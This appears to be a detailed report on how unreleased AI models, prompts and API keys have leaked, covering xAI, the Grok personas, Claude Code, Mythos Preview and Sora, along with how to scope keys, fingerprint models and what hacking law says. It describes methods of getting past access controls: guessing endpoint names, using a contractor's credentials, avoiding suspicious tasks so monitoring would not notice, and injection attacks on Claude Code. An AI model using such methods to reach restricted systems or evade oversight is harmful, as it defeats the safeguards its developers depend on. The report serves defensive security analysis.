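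For websites, the minimum is to make files private by default. A better design keeps drafts and published files in separate stores and lets the public site read only the store with published files. Someone then has to publish a file deliberately by copying it across, and a second person can approve that step. Colleagues who need to see a draft can use a link that expires after a few days.

The company should also search its own public sites from outside, while signed out. A script can download every page and program file, look for a source map beside each one, request a list of files from the content system, and fetch the newest packages from npm. It should also check the sitemap, a file that lists a site's pages for search engines. Nolan recalls that Apple's sitemap revealed the names of new iPhones in 2018, hours before the launch, and that in late 2025 Apple left debugging files active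 on its redesigned App Store site, which let anyone read the site's code.

To make the search reliable, staff can put a random string such as `hold-7f3a91` into every confidential draft and prompt. Ordinary text won't contain the string, so a match on a public page means something has leaked. The scan should run on a schedule and right after each release. Nolan points out that AI programming tools have made this kind of search much easier for outsiders, and a company can use the same tools to search first.

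### Whether prompts should be secret

Hiding prompts may seem pointless if users can get them anyway, and OWASP's guidance on system prompt leakage takes roughly that position. It advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or rely on it for security, and to keep passwords and access rules out of it. Even without seeing the exact wording, a user who talks to a chatbot for long enough can work out most of what it is instructed to refuse.

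Publishing prompts also lets outsiders examine them. In May 2025 xAI and Anthropic were among the few large AI companies that published theirs, according to techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. When Grok praised Hitler that July, reporters at outlets such as PolitiFact could examine the instructions that xAI had just changed. Willison wrote detailed notes on how Claude's prompt changed between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Openness has been selective, though. xAI promised in May to publish Grok's prompts, but it was the website's code that exposed the persona prompts in August. Grok 4 Heavy, a slower and more thorough version of Grok 4, would not reveal its prompt when Willison wrote about it in July.

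Others argue that prompts reveal plans and defences. A commenter quoted by InfoQ argued that attackers can more easily get around a program's defences against planted instructions if they know where those defences are, and can write text that imitates the prompt if they know what it says. VentureBeat warned that attackers could now design projects that trick Claude Code into running harmful commands before the user has agreed to trust those projects.

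The concern about revealing plans has less to do with prompts than it seems. The Mythos announcement was a draft blog post, and Claude Code's unshipped features were exposed by flags, comments and code. Publishing every prompt of every released product would have revealed neither. One prompt in the leak did contain secrets, which supports OWASP's position. Claude Code had an "undercover mode" for Anthropic's staff to use when contributing to public projects. Its prompt instructed the model not to mention internal code names, such as Capybara and Tengu. A search of the finished text would have caught any forbidden names without the need to list them in the prompt.

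The concern about defences is stronger, but again it applies mainly to code. The leak included more than 2,500 lines that check commands before Claude Code runs them. An attacker can now study those checks and test thousands of disguised commands against them without Anthropic noticing. The leak also revealed a defence against competitors who record Claude Code's traffic to train their own models. The server could add descriptions of fake tools to the prompt, which would spoil the recordings. This decoy loses most of its value once people know about it. The command checks should work even if everyone can read them, and OpenAI, Google and Mistral accept that risk by publishing the code of their programming agents. By July 2026 Willison could read the code of xAI's agent as well, and he found something users would want to know about, which was code, disabled by xAI, for uploading their sessions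 to cloud storage.

The Grok personas are the best example of a leak that allowed useful scrutiny. Someone who read only the disclaimer would not have known that xAI had told the model to act like an authority. The AI-written assessment in the OECD's *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025) classed the affair as an incident because Grok's answers had already done harm, for example by spreading conspiracy theories. The leak itself did little harm beyond embarrassing xAI, and it may have helped users of the therapist persona.

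On this evidence, a company should publish the prompts of its released products and write them expecting critics to read them. Prompts for unreleased products can stay on the server until launch, since a company is entitled to change its plans privately and a persona prompt is easy to copy. Decoys and the exact rules that filters use to spot misuse can stay secret for longer, but they should be kept in separate systems on the server, where the model cannot repeat them to users.

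## Giving keys and early access to staff, contractors and partners

The server's access check has to let in the staff, contractors and partners who need a model before its launch. The model then stays private only if they don't let anyone else use their access.

### How a key grants access

Software that calls a model through the API sends an API key, a long random string that the company has issued to an account. The server uses the key to find the account and treats the request as coming from the account's owner. Anyone who copies the key has the owner's access until the key expires or the company revokes it. A partner's account on a website works similarly, with a password in place of the key.

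By default, a key often has all the rights of its account. If an engineer can call 60 models, so can a forgotten test script that contains the engineer's key. If the account has access to "all models in the test environment", the key also works for any model that somebody deploys there later, even though nobody decided to grant that access.

### The xAI key on GitHub

In 2025 an xAI employee left a key in a public GitHub repository. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys was the first to publicise the leak. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for keys, found that the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models. They included the unreleased Grok version `grok-2.5V`, the development model `research-grok-2p5v-1018`, and the private models `tweet-rejector` and `grok-spacex-2024-11-04`. xAI seemed to have trained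 some of the models on data from SpaceX and Tesla.

GitGuardian had automatically alerted the employee on March 2. The key still worked on April 30, when GitGuardian wrote to xAI's security team. xAI told GitGuardian to file a report through its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding faults. The repository disappeared from GitHub within hours.

Removing a repository doesn't disable a key someone has already copied. KrebsOnSecurity does not report when xAI revoked the key, and xAI did not respond to its request for comment. No public evidence shows whether strangers used the key in those two months.

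Carole Winqwist of GitGuardian, which sells protection against leaked keys, warned that an attacker might alter the models or plant code in xAI's supply chain. The published evidence supports a narrower concern, that anyone with the key could query the models as if they were the employee. That is still serious for a model trained on a rocket company's internal data, because its answers may reveal some of that data.

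### Mythos Preview and the Discord group

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, less than two weeks after drafts in its open content store revealed the name. It withheld the model from the public because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and mentions about 40 more organisations.

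Members of a private channel on the chat service Discord, set up to collect information about unreleased AI models, were using the model the same day. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group used that person's access and guessed the model's online location from how Anthropic had named earlier models.

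The Discord group used Mythos regularly for the next two weeks for "building simple websites" (Bloomberg, quoted in Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*). The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks so that Anthropic would not notice. Bloomberg broke the story on April 21, after the group supplied screenshots and a live demonstration.

Anthropic said that day that it was investigating a report of "unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems, and it told CBS News much the same on April 22 (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). This is reassuring about Anthropic's servers, but outsiders were already able to send requests to Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted because of what people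 could do with it.

On April 23, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) still relayed Bloomberg's statement that the group had access. By April 28, Anthropic had revoked that access and reported no other access problems, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (CAL-CSIC, 2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre. The access therefore lasted between two and three weeks. The bulletin puts the number of people at three, but it also dates the launch a week late, so that figure may be unreliable.

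Anthropic later disclosed a case involving contractors in its own risk report, which rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) dates to August 14. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic received an outside tip in April and confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key. The contractors worked for data-labelling vendors, which rate and write training examples. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, and this access remained possible for several weeks.

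This is probably the Discord case, since both accounts involve contractors and the same model in the same month. But Bloomberg's source described one contractor with valid access, while the risk report describes several who obtained a key through a flaw.

### What is established

Nearly all the press accounts rely on Bloomberg's story, so their agreement adds little evidence. They differ on how the group learned Anthropic's naming conventions. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the group used data stolen from Mercor, a startup that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Hackers had entered Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool, and allegedly took about four terabytes. SiliconANGLE and Quiroz-Gutierrez also mention Mercor. The Next Web doesn't mention Mercor and says the group knew Anthropic's other addresses, while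 Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* says only that some clues "allegedly" came from the breach. The group also ran bots that searched GitHub and other sites, so it may have had several sources.

Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Cybersecurity Tool* (2026) says the group also used shared accounts and API keys belonging to authorised contractors, and attributes the claim to Bloomberg. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) links this access to vendors that test systems by attacking them. The other reports of Bloomberg's story mention only one contractor's access.

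| Point | How firm it is |
|---|---|
| Outsiders used Mythos Preview | Established: Bloomberg saw a demonstration, and Anthropic revoked the access |
| They came in through a vendor | Established: Anthropic and Bloomberg's source agree |
| A contractor's access made it possible | Well supported, and confirmed by Anthropic if the August finding is about the same case |
| The group guessed the location | Well supported, though the address itself is not public |
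| The guess relied on Mercor's data | Plausible, but accounts differ |
| Contractors shared accounts or keys | Unconfirmed |
| The group could use other unreleased models | A member's claim, made more credible by the August finding that contractors used several models |

### Why the guess worked

The group guessed the address, but Kyars (2026) argues in *Mythos* that on a properly designed system such a guess should get "a 404, a 403, or a long conversation with the security team". 404 and 403 are the web's codes for "not found" and "forbidden".

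The group needed both a location and credentials. The contractor had an account but didn't know where to send a request for Mythos until the guess. The vendor's system apparently recognised a valid evaluator but didn't check whether that evaluator's work included Mythos. If the August finding concerns the same people, they got the credentials in a different way, but the same check was apparently missing, because their key also worked for models outside their assigned work.

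Credentials limited to the contractor's assigned models, a standard precaution, would have stopped the group even though it had the address. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) calls the techniques "ordinary and well‑known".

### The loosest account

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access to Mythos, which made a leak nearly inevitable. A rough calculation supports this. If every account opens the same model, one person's lapse is enough to expose it, however careful the others are. Suppose each person has a one in 1,000 chance per month of losing a key, sharing a login or showing the model to a friend. With 50 people, the chance of at least one such lapse in a month is about 5%. With 3,000 people, it is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰,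 or about 95%.

The Discord group got in through a vendor that Anthropic was using to help develop its models. As far as anyone has reported, it did not use any of the launch partners' access. To know how closed a preview is, a company has to count everyone who can reach the model, including contractors whose accounts are older than the preview.

### The Sora testers

People with authorised access can also expose a preview on purpose. In November 2024 a few hundred artists were testing Sora, OpenAI's video generator, before its release. On November 26 some of them put up a page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, where anyone could type a prompt and get a Sora video. The page used the testers' access to send visitors' requests to OpenAI. In an open letter, the artists said OpenAI was using them as unpaid testers and for publicity, and objected to needing its approval to share their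 work. OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary. It paused early access for all the testers about three hours after the page went up, and released Sora on December 9.

The testers were entitled to use Sora, so checking which model they could call would not have helped, but limiting how much they could use it would have. If each tester could make 50 videos a day, ten protesters could have given the public at most 500 a day. If each tester has a separate key, a company can also cut off the keys behind a public page without affecting other testers, although it may still want to pause all access if it doesn't know how many testers are involved. Neither measure would have addressed the protesters' objections to the terms of the programme.

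### Keys that open very little

A safer key belongs to one person, serves one purpose and names the models it may call. Suppose a company lets an outside firm, Larch Testing, try an unreleased model. It might keep this record for one of the firm's keys:

```
key           k-5831
holder        J. Ortiz, Larch Testing
purpose       biology refusal tests
models        model-7
entry point   larch
daily limit   1,000 requests
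expires       today, 18:00
```

The server refuses a request if either this record or its register of models rules it out. The company has to write each model's name in full, because a pattern such as `model-*` would include `model-8` as soon as somebody deployed it.

If Ortiz also tests images, that work gets its own key, so if the key leaks, the company can tell which script it came from and revoke it without stopping the other tests. Shared accounts make this impossible. If 12 people at Larch use one password, the company can tell from the log only that somebody at Larch made a request. If one of them leaves, Larch has to give the other 11 a new password, and it will be tempted to put that off.

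Short expiry works best if nobody has to handle the key. Ortiz signs in each morning with a password and a second proof of identity, such as a hardware token, and the testing program then fetches a key for the day and keeps it in memory. No file contains a lasting key that someone could upload by accident. But anyone who can still sign in gets a new key the next morning. The contractor in the Discord group still had the job, so with daily expiry alone, the group would have regained access every day.

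The xAI key came close to the wide key in this comparison, which assumes a limit of 1,000 requests a day for both:

| | 60 models for 60 days | One model for one day |
|---|---|---|
| Models open at once | 60 | 1 |
| Model-days (models × days) | 3,600 | 1 |
| Most requests a thief could send | 60,000 | 1,000 |
| Average time left if it leaks at a random moment | 30 days | 12 hours |
| Still works two days after issue | Yes | No |

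The figure of 3,600 exaggerates the difference for a thief who wants one particular model. If the narrow key opens that model, the wide key is only 60 times worse, because of the extra time. But if the company spreads its narrow keys evenly over the 60 models, only one leaked narrow key in 60 will open the model the thief wants.

Narrow keys, which each cover one model for one day, also take more administration. An employee who needed all 60 models every day for 60 days would use 3,600 keys. Someone who works with two models on 40 working days needs 80, which is far too many to request by hand. A manager should approve the person, the models and the end date once, and software should then issue the daily keys.

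### A separate environment for each partner

The company should also give each partner its own entry point, with its own accounts, model list and logs. Larch's keys then fail everywhere else, and the company can shut Larch out without interrupting other partners. It can give the same model a different name for each partner, so that a name stolen from one would be useless at another and would show where the leak began.

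Each environment needs its own check that the filters are on. Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with models and rate them, ran for eleven months with a gap in their filters against biological and chemical weapons. The Next Web puts the number of chats at 133 million. Anthropic hadn't considered these platforms as a source of risk in its first risk report, in February 2026, and has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". Perhaps nobody looked closely because the contractors were authorised to be there.

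After models under test broke into real systems in the summer of 2026, Anthropic drew up rules for outside organisations that test its models with reduced safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), cyber tests should by default run in a sealed environment that can connect only to the model's API, with the API keys kept outside it. One way is to run a small relay program between the environment and the API that adds the key to each request. Neither the model nor the testers can then read the key, so testers can't accidentally publish it in a script.

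### Noticing a key in the wrong hands

GitGuardian found xAI's key early, but its alert went to the employee who had made the mistake, and the key stayed valid. A scanner should report to the system that issues keys, which can revoke the key within seconds and then notify its owner and the security team. Staff can delete the exposed file afterwards. Keys are easier to find if they all begin with the same few characters. A false alarm does no harm, because the issuing system can check whether the string is a live key before acting. Automatic revocation will sometimes interrupt a safe test, but that is acceptable for a preview, especially if the tester can get a new key by signing in again.

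An alert on first use might catch a key that people share in a private Discord channel, which scanning public code won't find. When an account calls a restricted model for the first time, the server sends a message to the employee who approved the account. Such a message on April 7 could have led that employee to ask why a contractor's account was calling Mythos. Misuse filters had little to detect in requests for simple websites, but this alert doesn't depend on what people ask the model.

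If 50 organisations each add 60 people at launch, a single security team notified of each person's first use will get 3,000 messages and probably stop reading them. Notifications could instead go to a contact at each organisation, who would get only 60 and could compare them with a list of colleagues.

The company also has to check its accounts regularly against the people who use them and the work they were assigned. Suppose Larch has 40 accounts on the server, but only 34 match its current staff list. Of the other six, four belong to people who have left, one is a shared login, and nobody recognises the last. The company closes all six. It then compares the models each remaining account can call with the models in Larch's contract, and finds two accounts with access to a model that Larch was never meant to test. Comparing names alone would have missed the Discord group's contractor, who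 was still employed. A weekly comparison of models could have caught the excess access if the company had a record of what each contractor was assigned.

### What the limits cost partners and testers

If a company limits each key to one model and one purpose, outside testers must tell it in advance what they plan to test. The company could then prepare for the test or delay a critic's key. It can reduce this problem by approving the model and the period without asking for the test questions, and by logging who called which model without recording the text. Models with reduced safeguards need closer monitoring, but testers can do some of it themselves. Anthropic asks evaluators to monitor their own tests and end any run that goes out of bounds.

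Its other rules also take work. Testers should verify the sealed environment before every evaluation, have the model try to escape from it under close supervision, and confirm that the tasks can be solved. A large testing organisation can manage this, but two researchers at a university may not be able to. The company could lend them a finished environment, but they would then depend on the company they are checking.

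A company can also stop access altogether. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the summer's incidents and resumed them once the new rules were in place. Such a pause is reasonable while a known fault is unfixed, but the company should also delay the launch so that testers don't lose time to find problems.

Inviting fewer organisations makes a leak less likely but excludes people with good reasons to use the model. Tech Brew, citing Axios, reports that CISA, the US agency that helps protect critical infrastructure, had no access to Mythos Preview while the Discord group was using it. A company can more safely invite more defenders if each account gives access only to the model its holder needs, and only until the work ends.

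## How outsiders find unreleased models and what the law says about using them

Many people besides the Discord group that used Mythos Preview collect information about unreleased AI models, and most of them only read what companies have published.

### Who looks, and where

Hobbyists follow AI companies much as other people follow unannounced phones, and sites such as TestingCatalog report their finds. Reporters look for the same things but usually check what they find with an expert and ask the company about it, as Nolan did with Anthropic's open content store. Security researchers, such as those at GitGuardian, want to find the fault behind an exposure. Competitors want to know what a company will launch next. Some people want a model without its safeguards, and they have the least reason to tell anyone what they find.

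Trackers compare each new version of an app or package with the last one to find new model names. They also watch model menus, proposed changes to public code, documentation that goes online too early, and comparison sites, where visitors vote on answers from models whose names they can't see. A new name shows only that somebody at the company prepared for a model, which may never launch, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra.

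News of an opening usually starts with a screenshot on X. Other users try it and post their own results, and then tracker sites and the press report it. This can happen within minutes, as it did with Kingfall. But the company also sees the posts and closes the opening. Anyone who wants to keep using a model therefore has a reason to stay quiet, as the Discord group did at first.

### Previews under code names

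Companies also deliberately make unreleased models available to the public under invented names. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) counted 20 such releases by nine companies in 2025 and 2026.

On August 20, 2026, a free model named Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many companies' models. According to OpenRouter's listing, *Ox Alpha* (2026), the provider had "chosen to remain anonymous during this preview". Programmers sent it billions of tokens within days. The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu* reported that Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, confirmed on August 26 that it had made the model. In a later stock exchange filing, Zhipu identified Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash.

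Hunter Alpha, which appeared anonymously on OpenRouter in March 2026, was an early version of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro. Xi found this confirmed in Xiaomi's release material. According to a news report reposted by LexisNexis (2026), the model had processed more than 160 billion tokens by mid-March, and companies use such anonymous launches to get unbiased feedback. Anonymity prevents users from judging a model by its maker's reputation.

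A company can test an unreleased model publicly without perfect secrecy. According to Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider*, the team behind the two-week trial of Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha in 2025 expected determined users to identify the models. It wanted only to prevent accidental leaks and discourage casual guessing. Both models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

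Users of a code-named model also take a risk, because they don't know who receives their text. SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026) found conflicting policies on user data. Ox Alpha's page said the provider kept prompts but did not train on them, OpenRouter's broader terms for anonymous previews allowed training, and a programming tool that offered the model advertised that nothing would be kept. Some companies would have wanted to know, before sending their code to Zhipu, that it had been on a US trade restriction list since January 2025.

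### Telling an accident from publicity

In both cases, a user typically sees an unfamiliar name, surprisingly good answers and no statement from a company. TestingCatalog wondered whether Kingfall was "a genuine slip or a calculated move to spark buzz", because it appeared just before OpenAI released o3-pro. The timing is weak evidence of a deliberate move, since some rival is nearly always about to release something.

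Signs of preparation are more useful. Ox Alpha had a public description, a price of zero, a planned end date and terms for users' data, which could not all have been prepared by accident. According to DEJAN's *Ox Alpha is GLM*, it also had a hidden prompt with instructions to give only its code name. Kingfall's "confidential" label and the list of internal-looking names in the Codex menu of April 2026 fit a mistake better. A company could stage a leak with a "confidential" label, but it would then face questions about its security.

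How long a model stays available is weaker evidence of whether the company exposed it deliberately. A company can end a stunt after 20 minutes, and the xAI key worked for at least two months, though nobody suggests that xAI wanted that.

The company's internal records could show whether a model was exposed deliberately or by accident. A deliberate launch would have advance approval and a planned start and end in the change history, and support staff would probably have known about it. An accident should have led to an alert or a complaint, followed by a hurried change and an incident report. Google has not published any such records for Kingfall, so the cause of its exposure remains unknown.

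### Testing which model is answering

To find out whether an API serves the model it claims to, an outsider can compare its replies with replies from a known copy of that model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test:

1. Choose about 25 prompts, for example the openings of Wikipedia articles, and ask for a short continuation of each.
2. Collect about ten replies per prompt from the known copy and ten from the API, with the same settings. A model picks its words partly at random, so even one model's replies will differ.
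3. Take two replies to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token. Average this count over pairs within the known copy's replies, pairs within the API's replies, and mixed pairs.
4. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third.
5. Shuffle all the replies into two random groups and repeat the calculation, about 1,000 times. If the real result is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, reject the idea that the two sources are the same.

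Suppose two replies from the known copy match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two from the API also match at 12, and a mixed pair matches at 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6, but it would be close to zero if the two sources were identical. If only 8 of 1,000 shuffles of the replies give a distance of 6 or more, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

In simulations, the test detected changes such as compressed weights or hidden watermarks about three times in four (a median power of 77.4%). It detected nearly every swap of one model for another, but only about 75% of some swaps within Meta's Llama family. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave different replies from Meta's own weights. A service's replies could differ because the provider had swapped the model, compressed the weights to save money, or handled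 a setting incorrectly.

Hidden prompts are a problem for this method. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that an added system prompt made the test wrongly reject honest providers 67% of the time. Chat apps nearly always add such a prompt, so someone who compares an app with the API will probably find a difference even if the weights are the same.

A more basic difficulty with an unreleased model is that outsiders have no known copy to compare it with. They can show that its replies differ from those of every public model they tried. They can also save the replies and compare them with the released model's later, but the company may have changed the model before release.

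### Newer tests

Parikh's method needs far fewer words. A tester asks a model to name a bird, a poet, a smell and so on, in one word each, and compares the answers with a record of how often each known model gives them. Most models name the same few things, so unusual answers are the most useful for identifying a model. Suppose one model answered "petrichor" in six of eight earlier trials and another in none of eight. With Parikh's scoring and 19 different answers on record, the chance of "petrichor" is (6 + 0.1) / (8 + 2) = 61% for the first model and 0.1 / 10 = 1% for the second. That one answer makes the first model 61 times as likely as the second, and the method multiplies such ratios over all the questions.

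Parikh identified the right model out of 94 from ten answers 54.5% of the time, and from 40 answers 92.5% of the time. A system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. Parikh then checked 96 services on OpenRouter, and 92 matched the model they claimed to offer. One service that claimed to offer Llama 4 Maverick gave answers that matched Google's Gemma 4, identified itself as Gemma, and billed for exactly as many tokens as Gemma would use. The provider insisted that it served Llama. Another mismatch probably came from turning reasoning off, so even a clear difference can be caused by settings rather than a different model.

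The method always picks one of its 94 known models, so it gives an unreleased model the name of its nearest relative. Parikh did not test whether it could recognise that none of the 94 fits. The most useful thing it could reveal is therefore the model's family, and families are harder to identify from very short answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compared 165 models by their single-token answers and assigned a model to the right family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. That paper's method was better at checking a claimed identity, wrongly accepting 7.3% of false claims and wrongly rejecting 7.3% of true ones.

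A model that answers only some of the requests is even harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it, adjusts for the provider's settings, and counts the replies that remain very surprising. In the main trials, another model answered 10% of 200 requests, and the test detected this between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the settings. Older tests, including Model Equality Testing, never detected it in the same trials with short replies. But API-TAIL never detected one substitute under ordinary settings. It also needs a copy of the claimed model's weights, which outsiders don't have for Claude or GPT.

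These results suggest that no outsider could have proved the Sonnet 4 routing error of August 2025 in its first weeks. The error affected 0.8% of requests then, so a test of 200 requests would have reached the wrong servers 1.6 times on average. Those servers also ran the same model as the correct ones.

### Token counts and Ox Alpha

Ox Alpha was an unusually good test of these methods because its identity became known within a week. Xi relied on facts about how a model is served, which its maker can't easily disguise. Only 6 of the 422 models in OpenRouter's catalogue matched Ox Alpha's context window and maximum reply length. Xi then sent identical texts to Ox Alpha and these candidates and compared the token counts. Models from one family usually split text in the same way, so if one has a longer hidden prompt, the difference in counts should be the same for every text. Ox Alpha's count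 was always 75 tokens higher than GLM-5.3's.

Three unrelated models also showed a nearly constant difference on short questions, but the difference varied on longer texts, ranging from 69 to 77 for one of them.

Xi attributed Ox Alpha to the GLM-5.3 line on August 23, three days before Zhipu confirmed it. This is only one success, and Xi did not publish a timestamped prediction in advance. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) warns that two models in one family may split text differently, and that some services don't reveal token counts. The developer known as unclecode compared nine technical features and also found that Ox Alpha resembled GLM-5.3, but told users that "matching fingerprints prove shared infrastructure, not identity". Xi's procedure sensibly allows the answer "cannot attribute" when the evidence is thin.

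Other people were much less careful about identifying the model. *Хто стоїть за новою ШІ «стелс-моделлю» Ox Alpha* (Сизов, 2026) describes an article that first pointed to GLM and then, in an update, to Microsoft. One Reddit post argued that the model couldn't be Chinese, and another expressed high confidence that it was.

All these tests work less well if the provider tries to defeat them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes providers that recognise test questions and answer them with the genuine model, or mix two models at random. In an accidental exposure, nobody has prepared the model to mislead testers, but testers have little time. In the 20 minutes that Kingfall was exposed, a person could have typed Parikh's 40 questions but could hardly have typed the 250 requests that Model Equality Testing needs.

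### Why a model's own account is weak evidence

The quickest test is to ask the model what it is. When Reuters asked Hunter Alpha, its replies described it as "a Chinese AI model primarily trained in Chinese" and gave May 2025 as the end of its training data. Intelligibberish's *Hunter and Healer Alpha* (2026) treats this as evidence that the model came from DeepSeek, whose own chatbot gave the same date, but the model was Xiaomi's.

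A model cannot inspect its own weights to find out who made it. Its answer comes from its prompt or from patterns learned in training, which may include text written by or about other companies' models. One service that Parikh tested identified itself as DeepSeek in its replies, but its reasoning included a line about being "trained by Google". Xi counted about 300 attempts by users to make Ox Alpha reveal its maker, none of which produced a credible answer.

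Models sometimes identify themselves correctly. Pony Alpha, another code-named preview, identified itself as GLM under certain prompts, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5* (2026), and it was Zhipu's GLM-5. But nobody could know that from the reply alone. The same caution applies to any hidden prompt that a model repeats, including Ox Alpha's. If the same text appears in many separate conversations, it is more likely to be copied than invented, although only the company can confirm the wording.

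### What people did with the access

| Case | What users are known to have done | How the public knows |
|---|---|---|
| o1, 2024 | Tried pictures and a large file | Users' posts |
| Kingfall, 2025 | Drew graphics and compared them with Claude 4's | Users' posts |
| Grok, July 2025 | Some provoked it into extremist replies | Grok's public posts |
| Codex menu, April 2026 | Used the models for real programming work | Users' posts |
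| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Built simple websites in private for two weeks | The group's account to Bloomberg |
| Ox Alpha, August 2026 | Ran benchmarks, wrote code, tried to identify the maker | Posts and OpenRouter's figures |
| xAI key, 2025 | Unknown | xAI has published no logs |

Grok and Ox Alpha differ from the other cases because Grok was a released product with a faulty prompt and Ox Alpha's users had the provider's permission. Most of the recorded conduct in the other cases looks like curiosity and showing off.

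Benchmarks that people run in the first hours deserve little trust. Ben Davis, a developer, tested Ox Alpha on ten programming tasks, and it scored above 80%, compared with 65% for Claude Fable 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Davis warned that ten tasks was a very small sample. On the full set, Ox Alpha scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium setting.

There is very little public evidence that anyone has done serious harm with an unreleased model they were not supposed to have. That is only slightly reassuring, because the people who post their results mostly have nothing to hide. Suppose 2,000 people use an exposed model, 10 of them misuse it, and 40 post about what they did. If the 40 were a random sample, there would be only an 18% chance that it included any of the 10. The real chance would be lower, because someone planning a cyberattack won't post about it. The public learned of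 the Discord group only because its members talked to a reporter. Companies have better evidence in their logs but rarely publish it.

### The US law on unauthorised access

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding one's authorised access. For years courts disagreed about whether people broke this law if they were allowed to use a computer but used it for a forbidden purpose.

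On June 3, 2021, the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Van Buren v. United States* that a Georgia police sergeant had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The sergeant, Nathan Van Buren, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database, but he was entitled to use the database. The court described the test as "gates-up-or-down": a person either can or can't access a system, or a certain area within it.

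In a footnote, the court declined to decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether limits in contracts and policies count too. The security expert Bruce Schneier finds this puzzling in *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA* (Schneier on Security, 2021), since the ruling seems to address that point. Orin Kerr, a law professor who had urged the court to count only technical limits, told the ABA Journal that the decision "doesn't answer everything". The digital rights group EFF reads the ruling as a sign that a company can't easily make a breach of its terms of service a crime through clever wording.

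The closest American case to the o1 exposure involved AT&T's website, which in 2010 filled in an iPad owner's email address on the login page if the web address contained the owner's SIM card number. Daniel Spitler discovered that changing the number brought up other people's email addresses, as LexPlug's *United States v. Andrew Auernheimer* explains. Spitler and Andrew Auernheimer collected about 114,000 addresses. A New Jersey jury convicted Auernheimer, who received a 41-month sentence.

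On April 11, 2014, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the conviction because the trial was held in the wrong state. According to FindLaw, the only link to New Jersey was that about 4% of the email addresses belonged to people there. The court did not decide whether changing the number had violated the CFAA, so the case does not establish that editing a web address is legal, although people sometimes cite it as proof. In a footnote, the court said that New Jersey's own law required somebody to get past a barrier such as a password, and Seyfarth's *Third Circuit Signals Pro-Defendant Interpretation* (2014) took this as a hint that the judges favoured a narrow reading of the CFAA.

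### The UK and the EU

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is stricter in that it applies whether or not there is a barrier. A person commits an offence by using a computer to try to access a program or data while knowing that the access is unauthorised. In 2005 a London magistrates' court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, who had altered the web address of a charity's donation page after he began to suspect that the site was fake. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it shows how broadly the Act can be read.

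In the EU, Directive 2013/40 requires member states to punish intentional access "without right" that infringes a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Its introduction says that breaching terms of service should not by itself lead to criminal liability, a question that Van Buren left open. Member states can adopt stricter laws, so liability may differ between countries.

### Three situations

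Someone who selects a model from a menu, as people did with Kingfall and in Codex, has the strongest legal position. The company's own software offered the model and its server responded, so in the language of Van Buren the gate was up. A "confidential" label weakens this position a little because it gives the user notice that the company may not have intended the access. American courts have not decided whether such a notice can close a gate. In Britain, a prosecutor could use the label to show that the user knew the access was unauthorized, but would still have to explain why the menu offered the model to everybody.

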